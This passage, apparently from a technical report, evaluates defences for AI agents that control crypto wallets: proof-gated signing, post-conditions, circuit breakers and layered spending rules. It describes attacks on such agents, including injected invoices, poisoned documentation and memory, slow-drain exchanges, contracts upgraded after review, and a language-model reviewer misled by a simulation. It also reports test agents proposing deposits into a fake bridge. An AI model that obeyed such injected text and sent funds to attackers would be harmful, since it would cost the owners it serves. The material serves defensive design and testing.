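| Proof-Gated Signing | 131 (93.6%) | 117 (97.5%) | $42,000 |

Ghosh designed both the suite and the defence, and the percentages depend heavily on the choice of attacks, so they can't predict how often the system would stop real attacks. The allowlist beat simulation alone largely because most of the attackers' contracts weren't on it. It would have done worse if more attacks had used approved contracts. Ghosh also didn't measure how often real transactions behave differently in execution than in simulation, and considers measuring this the most valuable next step.

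Simulation alone missed all 50 cases that involved drift. With Proof-Gated Signing, the attacker gained nothing in any of them. The wallet reverted the transaction in 40 cases. In the other 10, a bot read the post-conditions in the pending transaction and looked for a price change small enough to satisfy them. It found no profitable one, because the tolerance was only 1% and it would have had to pay the exchange's 0.3% fee twice. The same bot took between $13,300 and $32,300 per case from an unguarded wallet.

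A bot might succeed with a larger trade or on a cheaper exchange. Ghosh estimates that an informed bot can take up to roughly the tolerance, about 100 dollars on the 10,000 USDC swap. A tighter tolerance reduces this amount but makes more swaps revert when prices move for ordinary reasons.

Ten of the reverted cases were payments in a token whose owner could change its transfer fee. The owner set the fee to zero before the simulation and raised it to between 30% and 90% before execution. The wallet still sent exactly the intended amount, so its own balance looked right, but the payee received only part of the money. The guard catches this by also requiring that the payee receive a minimum amount. Ghosh's first draft had counted the intended amount as paid, and an independent audit found the flaw. Without checks on the amount received, the system prevented 86.4% of the harmful cases.

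The post-conditions added a median of about 41,000 gas per transaction, mostly for reading balances before and after. With ether at 2,500 dollars, that costs 10 cents at a gas price of 1 gwei and about 1 dollar at 10 gwei. The guard took a median of 163 milliseconds per decision, and 95% of decisions took less than 275 milliseconds. Ghosh ran the guard next to a local copy of the chain, so a guard that fetches data from a remote provider would be slower.

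### Nine thefts within the rules

All nine failures came from one type of attack, a slow drain in which the agent makes 20 to 30 swaps on an exchange that the attacker controls. The exchange pays 98.5% of a fair quote. With fees, each swap loses about 1.8%, which is less than the policy permits for a single transaction, and the losses rule can't distinguish a dishonest exchange from an expensive one.

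The session budget eventually stopped the drain. The attacker gained $4,530 to $4,760 in each of the nine cases, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 in the unguarded versions of the attack. The total stayed below the $5,000 budget, presumably because the guard refuses a swap if its worst-case loss would exceed the remaining budget. In the tenth variant, the guard refused the first swap because it would have lost too much.

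This is a clear case of in-policy loss, and the owner can calculate its size in advance. Under Ghosh's settings, an exchange could keep about 228 dollars of each 10,000-dollar swap at nominal prices without breaking the per-transaction rule, so about 20 swaps would exhaust the session's budget. Each new session starts with a new budget, so the owner also needs a daily or total limit, as with any per-session cap.

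Tightening the rules would stop more of these thefts, but would also block more honest trades. All three honest transactions that the guard refused were swaps of roughly $100,000 to $117,000 on an exchange with limited reserves. They cost 2.2% to 2.6%, less than the 3% limit, but because the guard also has to allow for the price band, it refuses any swap of this size that costs more than about 2.05%. An owner could narrow the band, but would then need a more accurate and more recent price.

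Honest transactions can also use up the session budget, because it counts ordinary fees and price impact as losses. Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 random honest transactions each, and 183 of the 200 passed. The budget blocked nine, in three of the five sessions, after 23 to 31 transactions. Of the other eight failures, four were expensive swaps and four were requests to withdraw more than the vault held. These sessions included a simple model of traders who kept the exchanges' prices close to the guard's reference prices. Without those traders, only 155 transactions passed.

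Ghosh suggests scaling the budget with trading volume. A busy agent would then run out less often, but an attacker who can make the agent trade more would also gain a larger budget to steal from. A fixed ceiling would still limit the total loss.

Some legitimate transactions also look like theft. A bridge, a service that moves assets between blockchains, takes money on one chain and delivers it later on another. The guard detects value leaving and nothing coming back, so it blocks legitimate and fake bridges alike. The owner has to approve a bridge explicitly before using it, much like a payee. The guard also doesn't track assets such as collectible tokens, and signed permits never reach it as transactions.

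### A language model as the reviewer

An owner might instead ask another language model to review each transaction. Ghosh gave Claude Opus 5.5 the user's task and the decoded calls, with labels for known addresses, and asked it to allow or deny each transaction. On a subset of 60 harmful and 60 honest cases, the model prevented 58.3% of the harmful ones, compared with 93.3% for Proof-Gated Signing.

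When the model also received the simulated effects, it approved 98% of the honest cases instead of 85%, but it still prevented only 58.3% of the attacks. The simulation helped the model catch the exchange that pays 1% in all five cases, up from one, but it also led the model to approve an attack through an upgradeable exchange in all five cases, up from two. The attacker replaced that exchange's code only after the review, so the simulation looked clean, and the model treated evidence about the old state as evidence about the transaction that would execute. Five cases are too few to measure this effect precisely.

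The reviewer flagged some risks that the guard doesn't check for. It rejected all five large swaps with a minimum return of zero based on the calls alone, before any bot had attacked them. But it approved every deposit into a fake bridge and two of five invoices that paid the attacker instead of the supplier. A list of approved payees would have stopped those two payments without needing to interpret the invoices.

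*DeepTx* (2025) reports high precision and recall for a system in which several language models review simulated transactions and reach a consensus. Its test set covered only phishing, so the result provides little evidence of how the system would handle a contract that becomes harmful after the review.

Ghosh also let two Claude models operate the wallet themselves in 20 episodes, 12 of which contained injected instructions. Both models ignored a forged invoice and a promoted fake exchange, but both proposed a deposit into a fake bridge that they had found in poisoned documentation, which the guard blocked. Ghosh had told the models that they were on a test network, which may have affected how careful they were.

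### Why a minimum output is not enough

Ordinary swaps already have a kind of post-condition. Uniswap's *Swaps* describes exchange contracts that take a minimum amount to receive, `amountOutMinimum`, and a deadline after which the swap reverts. Uniswap's interface calculates the minimum from the current exchange rate, with a default tolerance of 0.5%. For the 10,000 USDC swap, the minimum is 9,900.25 dollars, stricter than the guard's 9,850.50. A correct setting would therefore have stopped the ordinary sandwich attacks in Ghosh's tests.

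But the agent chooses `amountOutMinimum`, and in those attacks the misled agent had set it to zero. The guard derives its own minimum from the simulation, regardless of the agent's setting. It also covers the rest of the wallet. If the agent adds a small transfer to a thief after the swap, the swap can still return the full amount and satisfy `amountOutMinimum`. That setting also can't limit allowances or require that a payee receives the money.

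A minimum based on a bad quote gives no protection even if everybody is honest. The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems* (2026) describes a person who in March 2026 swapped $50.4 million of tokens for tokens worth about $36,000. An outdated technical limit had caused the quoting software to reject better offers, so the order's minimum came from the only offer left. According to DeFi Rate's *A $50M Lesson*, the swap returned 0.7% more than its terms required. The interface had warned of a 99.9% price impact, and the user had ticked a box to accept it.

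Ghosh's loss rule compares the two sides of the swap using outside prices. It would have allowed a loss of at most about $1.5 million, so it would have refused this trade. It would also have refused the better offers, which would have returned $5 million to $6 million. After the incident, the lending platform Aave, whose website the person had used, announced that it would block swaps with a price impact above 25% by default.

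### Post-conditions in wallets and blockchains

MetaMask now enforces simulations on-chain for smart-contract accounts in its browser extension, by default when the user interacts with a contract that MetaMask doesn't trust. If the real result doesn't match the simulated preview, the transaction reverts and the user pays only the network fee. This would stop both a red-pill attack and the theft that Scam Sniffer describes. But it relies on the user to judge the preview. If an agent confirms a preview that shows $50 million leaving and $36,000 arriving, enforcement doesn't prevent the loss, so an agent's wallet also needs a policy on which previews to accept.

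*DeFiFlowBench* (2026) describes a related design, PACE, that binds an approved simulation report to the exact bytes of the transaction. A smart-contract account enforces the approval, so the agent can't substitute a different transaction. Fixing the bytes alone doesn't guarantee the simulated outcome, because the same bytes can have a different effect after a contract changes.

Some blockchains build post-conditions into every transaction. Stacks' *Post Conditions* explains that the sender lists which assets may move and in what amounts, and that the network aborts the transaction if a contract tries to move more. Stacks warns developers that these conditions cover what an account sends but not who receives it. A condition could therefore stop an agent from sending more than 40 dollars, but couldn't guarantee that the translator gets the money. The software that builds the transaction also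 writes the conditions, so an owner who doesn't trust the agent needs a signing service to write or check them.

Ethereum has no built-in equivalent, but *EIP-7906* (Forshtat, Nacson and colleagues, 2025) proposes one. At the end of a transaction, a contract could read the complete list of changes, including those to balances, stored data and code, and cancel them if they broke a rule. Ghosh's wallet checks only the items that the guard listed before signing, so it could miss an allowance for an address that never appeared in the simulation. A contract with the complete list could detect that allowance. The proposal is still a draft and depends on another draft that would add a new type of transaction.

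Forshtat and colleagues warn that a rule is unreliable if it takes its reference price from the blockchain after the transaction has run, because the transaction may have moved that price. They recommend amounts fixed at signing, like the guard's minimum of 3.9402 ether. Even a rule with a complete list of changes covers only the transaction that carries it, so it can't stop other transactions from withdrawing tokens under an earlier approval.

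## Circuit breakers: detecting abnormal behaviour and stopping the agent

In Ghosh's slow-drain attacks, each swap stayed within the per-transaction limit, and the theft was visible only across 20 or 30 swaps. A circuit breaker that detects this kind of pattern can halt the agent, but some money is usually gone by then.

### From the first signal to the restart

The translator's firm could write its breaker, which trips at the tenth payment in an hour, like this:

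```
state:  mode = closed,  recent = empty list

request to pay:      if mode = open, refuse
after each payment:  add its time to recent, drop times over an hour old
                     if recent has 10 entries:  mode := open, alert owner
reset (owner only):  mode := closed,  recent := empty list
```

The circuit breaker tracks the number of payments in the past hour and trips at a threshold of ten. The software then refuses every request until the owner resets the breaker.

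Before resetting the breaker, the owner has to find out what happened. If the agent was paying a backlog of genuine invoices, the owner can restart it, perhaps with a higher threshold for the day. If somebody has planted instructions in the agent's memory, a restart lets the thefts continue. The reset also clears the count, so the agent could make ten more payments before the breaker trips again. To help the owner investigate, the software should save the payments that tripped the breaker, the text the model had read, and any signed transactions still pending. Microsoft's TokenOps, for example, records which step and policy ended a run.

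The agent must not be able to change `mode`, and restarting the agent's software must not set it back to closed.

### Closed, open and half-open

These names come from software engineering, where Michael Nygard popularised the pattern in his 2007 book *Release It!*. As in an electrical circuit, "closed" means that requests flow and "open" means that they don't. Suppose a program depends on a server that has stopped responding. After five failures in a row, the breaker opens and the program stops sending requests. A minute later, the breaker becomes half-open and allows one request as a test. The breaker closes if that request succeeds and reopens for another minute if it fails.

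Automatic retesting works well for a server because a failed request does almost no harm and a successful one shows that the server is back. With payments, the test can lose money. If an attacker still controls the agent, the test payment goes to the attacker but is recorded on the network as a success. The breaker would then close and allow the rest of the theft. Even if the breaker stayed open, hourly test payments of 100 dollars would lose 2,400 dollars a day.

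Software can safely retest things that don't move money, such as whether a price source is responding. Only the owner should restore the agent's authority to pay, and can do so gradually. For example, the agent might pay only established suppliers for the first day after a restart, up to 20 dollars per payment.

### What to measure

| Signal | What it can catch | What it misses | Harmless cause of a halt |
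|---|---|---|---|
| Spending speed | Runaway loops and fast thefts | A single large payment, or a theft just below the threshold | A backlog of genuine invoices |
| Repeated failures | An agent that is stuck or testing the rules for gaps | Thefts in which every payment succeeds | A congested network or a price source that is down |
| New recipients | Payments redirected to strangers | Theft through an established supplier's address | Several new translators in one week |
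| Portfolio loss | Bad trades that obey every cap | Losses hidden by rising prices | A fall in the whole market |
| Deviation from past behaviour | Patterns that no rule describes | Behaviour that changes gradually | A new kind of task |

An owner can combine signals. A breaker that trips on either ten payments in an hour or three new recipients in a day catches more thefts than either test alone, but it also causes more false alarms. Requiring both conditions causes fewer false alarms but misses more thefts.

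Coinbase's auto-stop feature for trading agents, released on 11 November 2026, uses portfolio loss as its trigger. According to the company's description, quoted in PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026), the owner chooses a percentage loss, and if the portfolio falls by that much, the agent stops placing trades until the owner turns trading back on in the Coinbase app. The Paypers gives the example of a 5% threshold, which would stop the agent when a 10,000-dollar portfolio fell to 9,500 dollars.

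The total loss can exceed 5% even with auto-stop, because the portfolio still holds its assets after trading stops. If everything is in ether and ether falls another 20% overnight, the portfolio drops from 9,500 dollars to 7,600. A breaker that also sold the holdings would prevent this, but it would sell at whatever the market price was at that moment.

Measuring a loss also requires a correct valuation. DX Terminal Pro periodically eliminated the token with the lowest market value and compensated its holders from a reserve. In a test before the launch, Barton and colleagues saw the price of one such token, DOGPANTS, crash during its elimination, and the agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours. A breaker based on market prices would have counted the crash as a loss and left out the compensation. It would have tripped for the wrong reason, although stopping the agents would have helped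 them, since many were selling tokens they might have done better to keep.

### How far from normal is too far

A breaker that measures deviation from past behaviour needs a number for "abnormal". The usual choice is

*z* = (*x* − μ) / σ

where *x* is the new measurement, μ is the agent's past average and σ is the standard deviation, which describes how much the measurements normally vary.

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) describes an economy in which agents from different owners write the contracts that govern their joint projects. A component called the Guardian compares each agent's behaviour with that agent's baseline. It freezes a task if the behaviour deviates by more than two standard deviations, or if the agent exceeds 40 tool calls or 120 messages. Two independent scoring programs running outside the blockchain have to agree that the behaviour is abnormal, and a contract applies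 the freeze. Agents can't change the thresholds, and only a panel of people can lift a freeze. More than three freezes within 20 minutes trigger an Emergency Stop.

If harmless measurements follow a normal distribution, 2.28% of them lie more than two standard deviations above the average. Ruan and Zhang assume this false-alarm rate but have not measured it. At that rate, 1,000 checks would cause about 23 false freezes, more than enough to trigger an Emergency Stop if they happened within 20 minutes. Requiring two scorers to agree would reduce the rate to about one false freeze in 1,900 checks, but only if their errors were independent. An unusual but legitimate task would probably get a high score from both.

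Payments often don't follow a normal distribution either. If the translator's firm receives an average of two invoices a day, at random, the standard deviation is about 1.4, and five or more payments in a day exceed the threshold. This happens on about 5.3% of days, so the firm would get about 19 false alarms a year, compared with about 8 at the normal distribution's rate of 2.28%.

An attacker can also gradually raise the baseline. If the software keeps updating the average, an agent that spends 10% more each week may never look abnormal, even though its spending will double in just over seven weeks. A fixed cap stops this because it doesn't rise with the agent's spending.

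### False alarms at scale

DX Terminal Pro's software called the model 7.5 million times in 21 days. Suppose a breaker had checked every call and wrongly tripped once in 10,000 checks. It would have halted agents 750 times, or about 36 times a day. With 3,505 vaults, that is about one false halt for every five owners, which many of them might accept. But if the operator spent ten minutes investigating each halt, the work would take six hours a day.

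Most of those investigations would find no attack. If one check in a million coincided with a real attack, and the breaker caught every attack, only seven or eight of roughly 758 halts would be responses to real attacks. With so few real attacks, the people who approve resets could develop approval fatigue too. To limit false halts to one a day, the breaker could wrongly stop the agent only once in about 357,000 checks.

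Waiting for a second abnormal check before halting the agent avoids some false alarms but delays the halt. In DX Terminal Pro, each agent called the model 12 to 15 times an hour, so a second check would have come four or five minutes later. A second check also wouldn't prevent a false alarm when a legitimate task looks unusual at both checks.

A breaker can instead start with a milder response. Microsoft's TokenOps switches an agent to a cheaper model once it has used about 80% of its budget. It halts the agent only at the cap, because stopping a legitimate run causes an outage. In 27 trials, TokenOps reduced the average cost of a run from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents, and the number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26. The trials covered the cost of model calls, not payments, and didn't measure how often TokenOps halted a run by mistake. For a payment agent, a similar first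 step would be to require approval for new recipients while letting routine invoices go through.

### Four ways to stop an agent

| Method | Typical delay | What it stops | What can still move money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the model loop | Under a second, or until the current step ends | New tool calls | Scripts the agent has already started, and anybody with a copy of the key |
| Refuse signatures | Under a second | New transactions and permits from that key | Transactions already signed, and addresses with a token approval |
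| Revoke the session key | The next block: up to 12 seconds on Ethereum, about 2 on Base | Operations with that key that have not yet executed | Addresses with a token approval, and any other session keys |
| Pause the wallet contract | The next block, as above | All the agent's calls through the wallet | Addresses with a token approval |

The delays apply when the network isn't congested and the owner offers a high enough fee. A breaker can combine the methods by refusing signatures immediately and then sending the transaction that pauses the wallet.

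Coinbase warns that clearing a chat or deleting the agent's installed instructions doesn't revoke the agent's access. The owner has to revoke it in the account's security settings.

After the halt, the owner still has to deal with the agent's pending transactions and the permissions it granted. They can replace the transactions, set token approvals to zero and cancel unused ERC-3009 authorisations. The USDC contract accepts such a cancellation if the paying account signs it, so the signing service must keep signing the owner's cancellations while it refuses the agent's requests.

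A halt can also interrupt a task at a bad moment. Alqithami's checklist for agents on blockchains includes both a fast, reliable kill switch and the ability to recover from a multi-step task that fails partway, by compensating for the completed steps or undoing them. Suppose an agent has borrowed 5,000 USDC against ether worth 10,000 dollars, and the lending platform can sell the ether if the loan exceeds 80% of its value. If ether falls by more than 37.5%, the collateral is worth less than 6,250 dollars and the platform can start selling. A halted agent can't repay part of the loan to prevent this.

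The halted state should therefore still allow actions that reduce risk. Coinbase's spending caps, for example, exempt closing positions and never block order cancellations. But if an attacker may control the agent, the owner or a separate program should take these actions, because closing a position at a bad price can lose money.

### How much the agent can spend before it stops

Suppose a larger company's agent can make up to 10 payments a minute of up to 100 dollars each. The breaker needs 30 seconds to detect abnormal spending, and the pause takes another 12 seconds to get into an Ethereum block. During those 42 seconds, the agent can spend

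10 × 100 × 42/60 = 700 dollars

The general formula is

overshoot = *r* × *a* × (*t*<sub>detect</sub> + *t*<sub>halt</sub>)

where *r* is the highest payment rate and *a* is the largest payment.

| Time to detect | Time to halt | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 seconds, for a pause in the next block | 700 dollars |
| 30 seconds | 24 seconds, if the pause misses that block | 900 dollars |
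| 30 seconds | Almost none, if the signing service refuses | 500 dollars |
| 5 seconds | Almost none | About 100 dollars, or one payment |

The formula works only if other software enforces the maximum rate and amount in advance. A smart-contract wallet can make many payments in one transaction, so without those limits a thief could empty it before the breaker measured anything. Some breakers also need several payments to recognise a pattern. If this one tripped at the tenth payment in an hour, the agent could spend 1,000 dollars reaching the threshold. An owner who can't afford such losses needs lower advance limits, because even a faster breaker would allow the first payments.

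### ERC-7265: a breaker for a whole protocol

A breaker can also protect the contracts that hold agents' money. ERC-7265 is a proposed Ethereum standard for decentralised finance (DeFi) protocols, which are lending platforms and other financial services that run as smart contracts. It would halt token withdrawals from an entire protocol once a chosen metric crosses a threshold (Young, 2023). Blockworks' *DeFi ‘circuit breaker’ could drastically reduce hacks and thefts* attributes the proposal to Meir Bank and Philippe Dumonet and reports that DeFi lost about $292 million in 85 security incidents in the first half of 2023.

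The protocol sends all outgoing tokens through a breaker contract, which tracks how much enters and leaves. According to QuillAudits' *Defusing DeFi Hacks*, the limit is a percentage instead of a fixed amount, so it adjusts as the protocol grows. If a protocol holds 10 million dollars and allows a net outflow of 20% in four hours, then once a net 2 million dollars have left in that time, the breaker can make further withdrawals revert or hold the tokens and release them after a cooldown. Holding them keeps the protocol's accounts correct, because the protocol has already deducted the withdrawal from the user's balance.

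In The Block's *Ethereum community members propose new standard to mitigate DeFi hacks*, Bank argues that most protocols react too slowly to save anything, and that a breaker would stop an attacker from draining a contract in seconds. The attacker in the example could still take 2 million dollars, and more in the next four hours if nobody had fixed the flaw by then.

*(Breaking) Circuits on Ethereum*, an essay by an early critic of such breakers, concedes that the standard's main implementation resolves many of the author's objections, chiefly because it counts inflows as well as outflows. If a breaker counted only outflows, someone could deposit and withdraw the same 100,000 dollars twenty times to reach a 2-million-dollar limit and halt everyone's withdrawals. The author knew of no implementation in use when the essay appeared.

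An agent may also mistake a held withdrawal for a failed payment. Suppose it withdraws 40 dollars from the protocol directly to the translator, and the breaker holds the money. If the agent then pays from another account, the translator will have both payments when the cooldown ends.

| Design | What it halts | Who or what ends the halt | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase's auto-stop | An agent's trading | The owner | Available to customers since November 2026 |
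| TokenOps | The model calls of one run | An operator | Microsoft tested it in 27 trials, on model costs only |
| AgentCity's freeze | A task | A panel of people | Ruan and Zhang have planned an experiment with 50 to 1,000 agents |
| ERC-7265 | Withdrawals from a protocol | The end of the cooldown, if the breaker holds the tokens | Proposal with test code |

### When many agents do the same thing

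A breaker that monitors one agent can miss harm that many agents cause together, because each agent's record might show only one ordinary trade. On the third day of DX Terminal Pro, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought a token called FEET within one hour. The agents didn't communicate, but they all received the same market data, and each purchase raised the trading volume and momentum in the data that later agents received. In the largest sell-off of another token, POOPCOIN, agents made 438 sales with a median gap of 9.5 seconds.

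Barton and colleagues don't identify a single cause. The waves resemble ordinary speculation, but the agents' shared model, prompt structure and market data probably made them stronger. Giving agents different models might help less than owners hope, because different models tend to fail in similar ways, as Allen and colleagues point out. For example, prompts that break one model's safeguards often work on others.

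A market-wide breaker could count how many agents trade the same token in the same direction, but the threshold is hard to choose. Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 sell cascades, which they define as at least 10 vaults selling the same token within 10 minutes. A breaker with that threshold would have tripped about 185 times a day. Ten vaults were 0.3% of those active on the third day, so a useful threshold would have to grow with the number of agents.

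*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) proposes circuit breakers with tiered responses. The paper argues that very capable AI could first emerge from groups of cooperating agents, so safety measures should also cover the markets where agents trade with each other. The breakers would monitor for volatility, sudden increases in transactions between agents, one group taking an abnormal share of resources, and agents creating new tools unusually fast. The mildest response raises fees or limits the request rate for particular agents or one part of the market. The strongest pauses all non-essential agent activity. In DX Terminal Pro, a mild response could have been a higher fee on FEET for an hour while the other 11 tokens traded normally.

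Every halt would start an investigation, and full trading would resume only after investigators had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. Stopping an agent would also mean stopping any work it had delegated, so Tomašev and colleagues want the market to track delegated tasks. They also call for a safe way to resume those tasks if the halt proves unwarranted.

This design is an untested proposal, and it depends on a market whose operator controls every connection to the outside. DXRG had that kind of control because its own software called the model for every agent. But on an open blockchain, an agent that one exchange has halted can still trade on another.

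### Trapped funds, deliberate halts and the power to pause

A wider halt affects more people who have done nothing wrong, such as borrowers who can't repay their loans and firms that can't pay their suppliers. Exempting "essential" activity helps only if somebody has defined it beforehand, and an attacker may try to make a theft fit the definition. Depositors who expect a protocol to stop withdrawals soon also have a reason to withdraw now, which can push the outflow past the threshold that triggers a halt.

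People can also trip a breaker on purpose. In the 10-million-dollar protocol, a depositor with more than 2 million dollars can stop everyone's withdrawals by taking out their own money, for little more than the fees. They might profit if they had bet against the protocol's token. Halting a single firm's agent can be much cheaper. If the breaker counts refused payments, a competitor could trip it by emailing the agent a series of invoices that break its rules. The software can guard against this by blocking the sender first and halting the agent only if payments to other recipients also look abnormal.

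Anyone who can pause other people's money could freeze a competitor or demand payment for lifting a halt. Ruan and Zhang therefore require a panel of at least five people and exclude anybody connected to a participating agent. Two-thirds of the panel can also take away part of a corrupt member's deposit. Assembling the panel delays only the restart, because the Guardian's automatic freeze doesn't wait for it.

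A contract can further limit the power to pause payments by letting one person pause them without being able to move funds, and by ending the pause after 48 hours unless a larger group extends it. But if agents restart automatically when the pause ends, a compromised agent could continue stealing. The contract should therefore return control to the owners at that point but keep each agent halted until its owner restarts it.

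## Deciding which layer enforces which rule

Suppose a company gives an agent a wallet with 50,000 USDC. The agent pays about three supplier invoices a day, each for up to 500 dollars, and swaps up to 5,000 dollars at a time between USDC and ether. An interceptor, a signing service, a wallet contract and a circuit breaker can all enforce rules on this agent, and many rules could go in more than one of these layers.

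### A design for 50,000 USDC

One reasonable design divides the rules as follows. Network costs assume a gas price of 1 gwei and ether at 2,500 dollars.

| Rule | Layer | Reason | Running cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay only approved suppliers | Wallet contract | Nobody can reverse a payment to a thief | Under 1 cent per payment, 6 cents to add a supplier | A thief controls a supplier's address |
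| Pay at most 500 dollars at a time and 3,000 a day | Wallet contract | The cap holds even if an attacker controls the signing service | About 1 cent per payment | Losses up to the cap, every day |
| Swap only USDC and WETH, on one exchange, with the proceeds going to the wallet. Sell at most 5,000 USDC or 2 WETH per swap, make two swaps a day, and buy no more WETH once the wallet holds 4 | Wallet contract | These limits need neither judgement nor a price | 1 or 2 cents per swap | Swaps at bad prices |
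| Get back at least 97% of the value swapped | Wallet contract, using an on-chain price feed | An attacker could set the agent's own minimum to zero | At most about 10 cents per swap | A 3% loss per swap, or more if the feed is wrong |
| Pay at most 2,000 dollars and make two swaps in any 24 hours, and get back at least 99% | Signing service | The owner can adjust these limits in minutes | A fraction of a second per request, plus hosting | An attacker who controls the service can ignore them |
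| Pay an invoice only if it matches an order and a delivery | Response interceptor | A contract can't read orders or delivery notes | Milliseconds, or a model call for unclear cases | A forged invoice matches a real order |
| Ask the owner about invoices that don't match | Signing service | Somebody has to use judgement | 1.50 dollars for three minutes of the owner's time | The owner approves without reading |
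| Halt after ten payments in an hour | Circuit breaker in the signing service | Each payment may look normal on its own | Time spent on false alarms | Money leaves before the halt |
| Wait 48 hours before loosening any wallet rule | Wallet contract | The owner can cancel a thief's change | A two-day wait for each new supplier | Nobody reads the notification |

The swaps buy WETH, the token version of ether, because a thief with the agent's key could drain the wallet's ether by setting inflated fees. The wallet keeps only $20 of ether for fees.

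For an agent that makes three payments and two swaps a day, the on-chain rule checks cost about 30 cents a day at ordinary gas prices and 6 dollars a day at 20 gwei. At ordinary prices, one unclear invoice a day costs the owner more than all of these checks.

### The worst day

Suppose an attacker controls everything the model proposes. In the worst case, the attacker also controls an approved supplier's address and can forge invoices that match real orders. If they then break into the interceptor and the signing service, they can use the agent's key to send the wallet any request, and only the contract's rules still apply.

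| Source of loss | Attacker misleads the model | Attacker also controls the off-chain layers |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Two swaps of 5,000 dollars | 1% of 10,000 = 100 | 3% of 10,000 = 300 |
| Network fees | 20 | 20 |
| Total in dollars | 2,120 | 3,320 |

The breaker doesn't reduce the first total, because four payments of 500 dollars never reach its threshold. If a thief controls none of the suppliers' addresses, the payments go to real suppliers, who may return the money, so the loss could be as low as 120 dollars.

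Because the wallet's daily limits reset at a fixed time, an attacker in the second case could take 6,620 dollars within 24 hours by acting just before and just after a reset. At 3,320 dollars a day, emptying the wallet would take about 15 days, so somebody has to review the payments more often than that.

If the company had instead put every rule in the signing service and used an ordinary account, the second total would be the full 50,000 dollars.

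These totals leave out ordinary price changes. Four WETH are worth 10,000 dollars here, and a 20% fall in ether would cost the company 2,000 dollars even if every swap had been fair.

### Precise rules near the money, flexible rules off-chain

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* argues for a similar division. It places hard constraints near the wallet, including caps, approved counterparties, permitted assets, time windows and the power to revoke access. It keeps questions that require interpretation off-chain, such as whether an allowed counterparty is suitable or when to involve a person. A contract can enforce a cap, but it can't determine whether a malicious web page manipulated the model or whether a data service delivered anything useful.

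According to the chapter, on-chain rules can be rigid, expensive and too public. Expense is the weakest objection to the caps and lists in this design, since each check costs about a cent. Publicity matters more because it exposes the company's suppliers and what it pays them. The chapter suggests that zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, may eventually let a system show that a payment obeyed a private policy, but it describes them as a specialised technique for now.

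For off-chain judgements, the chapter recommends controls such as confidence thresholds, signed logs and referral to a person. It also recommends reviewing some decisions where the agent is suspiciously confident, because an attacker can manipulate an agent into sounding certain. The chapter doesn't test these design arguments on a working system.

There is a good case for keeping most of the policy off-chain. The owner can change it there in minutes, keep it private and apply one budget across several blockchains and exchange accounts. Off-chain software can also compare an invoice with an order to catch errors that a spending cap would miss. Every rule in a smart contract adds code that may contain a bug, possibly one that locks up the funds.

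The argument against enforcing spending rules off-chain is that whoever controls the off-chain software controls the money. In March 2026, an attacker exploited this at Resolv, which issues the stablecoin USR. Users deposited collateral, an off-chain service decided how many tokens they should receive, and the contract issued whatever amount the service approved. According to Halborn, an attacker with a stolen key deposited between 100,000 and 200,000 dollars and had the contract issue 80 million tokens. Halborn puts the loss at 23 million dollars, while CertiK's *Resolv Protocol Incident Analysis* puts it at about 26.8 million. The attacker received at least 400 tokens for each dollar deposited, so a contract rule that checked the number of tokens against the deposit would have blocked the transaction.

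A month later, KelpDAO lost $292 million in a single transaction. According to Runtime Verification, KelpDAO's contract worked as designed, but it relied on a single off-chain signer to authenticate messages from other blockchains, and the attacker had compromised that signer. Neither case involved an AI agent, but an agent's wallet that relies on one signing service has the same weakness.

A rule belongs in the contract if the contract can check it using only the transaction and a few stored values, and if breaking it could cost more than the owner is prepared to lose. Only a handful of rules meet both conditions, so most of the policy can stay off-chain. Some rules belong in both places. In this design, the signing service enforces a low payment cap that the owner adjusts every week, and the wallet enforces a higher one that rarely changes.

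### When a required service is down

Each payment in this design needs the invoice-matching service, the signing service and a provider that passes transactions to the blockchain. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all three work

0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 99.7%

of the time. AWS's *Availability*, a guide for people who run cloud services, gives this multiplication rule and notes that 99.9% allows for 8 hours and 45 minutes of downtime a year. Three such services allow for about 26 hours. AWS's *Availability with dependencies* warns that such figures are only rough, partly because services often do better than their providers promise.

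The agent makes about 1,100 payments a year, so around three of them would fall during an outage. If the software refuses payments during outages, those three suppliers wait a few hours, which hardly matters for an invoice due in 30 days.

Letting payments through unchecked could cost far more. An attacker who can overload the invoice-matching service can cause an outage whenever they like, so the 0.3% figure no longer measures the risk. If the software skipped every off-chain check during an outage, the attacker could take 3,320 dollars a day without breaking into anything. A limited exception would be safer, such as letting the signing service approve up to 200 dollars a day in payments to suppliers the company has paid before. An attacker who caused an outage could then gain at most that amount each day.

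Refusing every transaction is dangerous when the agent holds a falling asset. If the wallet holds 4 WETH and ether drops 20% during a six-hour outage, the company loses 2,000 dollars that a quick sale might have saved. The owner therefore needs a way to sell that doesn't depend on the agent or the signing service. In DX Terminal Pro, Barton and colleagues let owners close their vaults or liquidate them in an emergency.

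For this wallet, the contract could let the owner's key sell WETH for USDC at any time, on the approved exchange, with the proceeds staying in the wallet. The owner should enter the minimum price by hand because the 97% rule depends on a price feed, which may lag behind the market in a crash. If the feed still showed 2,500 dollars when ether traded at 2,400, a sale at the market price would return only 96% of the feed's value and the wallet would reject it. A thief with the owner's key could use this permission to sell at a very low price, but could sell only the WETH in the wallet.

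The exit also shouldn't depend on the same cloud provider as the other services. If all three run in one data centre and usually fail together, their combined availability is closer to 99.9% than to 99.7%, but one outage could disable both the agent and the owner's means of stopping it.

Price sources present a similar trade-off. If a swap can use either of two independent sources that are each up 99.9% of the time, AWS's formula gives a combined availability of 99.9999%, but an attacker has to corrupt only one. If both sources must agree, the attacker has to corrupt both, but availability falls to about 99.8%. Delaying a routine swap does little harm and the owner has a separate exit, so this company should probably require both sources to agree.

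### Layers that fail together

A second layer adds protection if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose two reviewers each miss 5% of forged invoices. If their mistakes are independent, 0.25% of the forgeries get past both. If they always miss the same invoices, 5% still get past both, and the second reviewer adds no protection.

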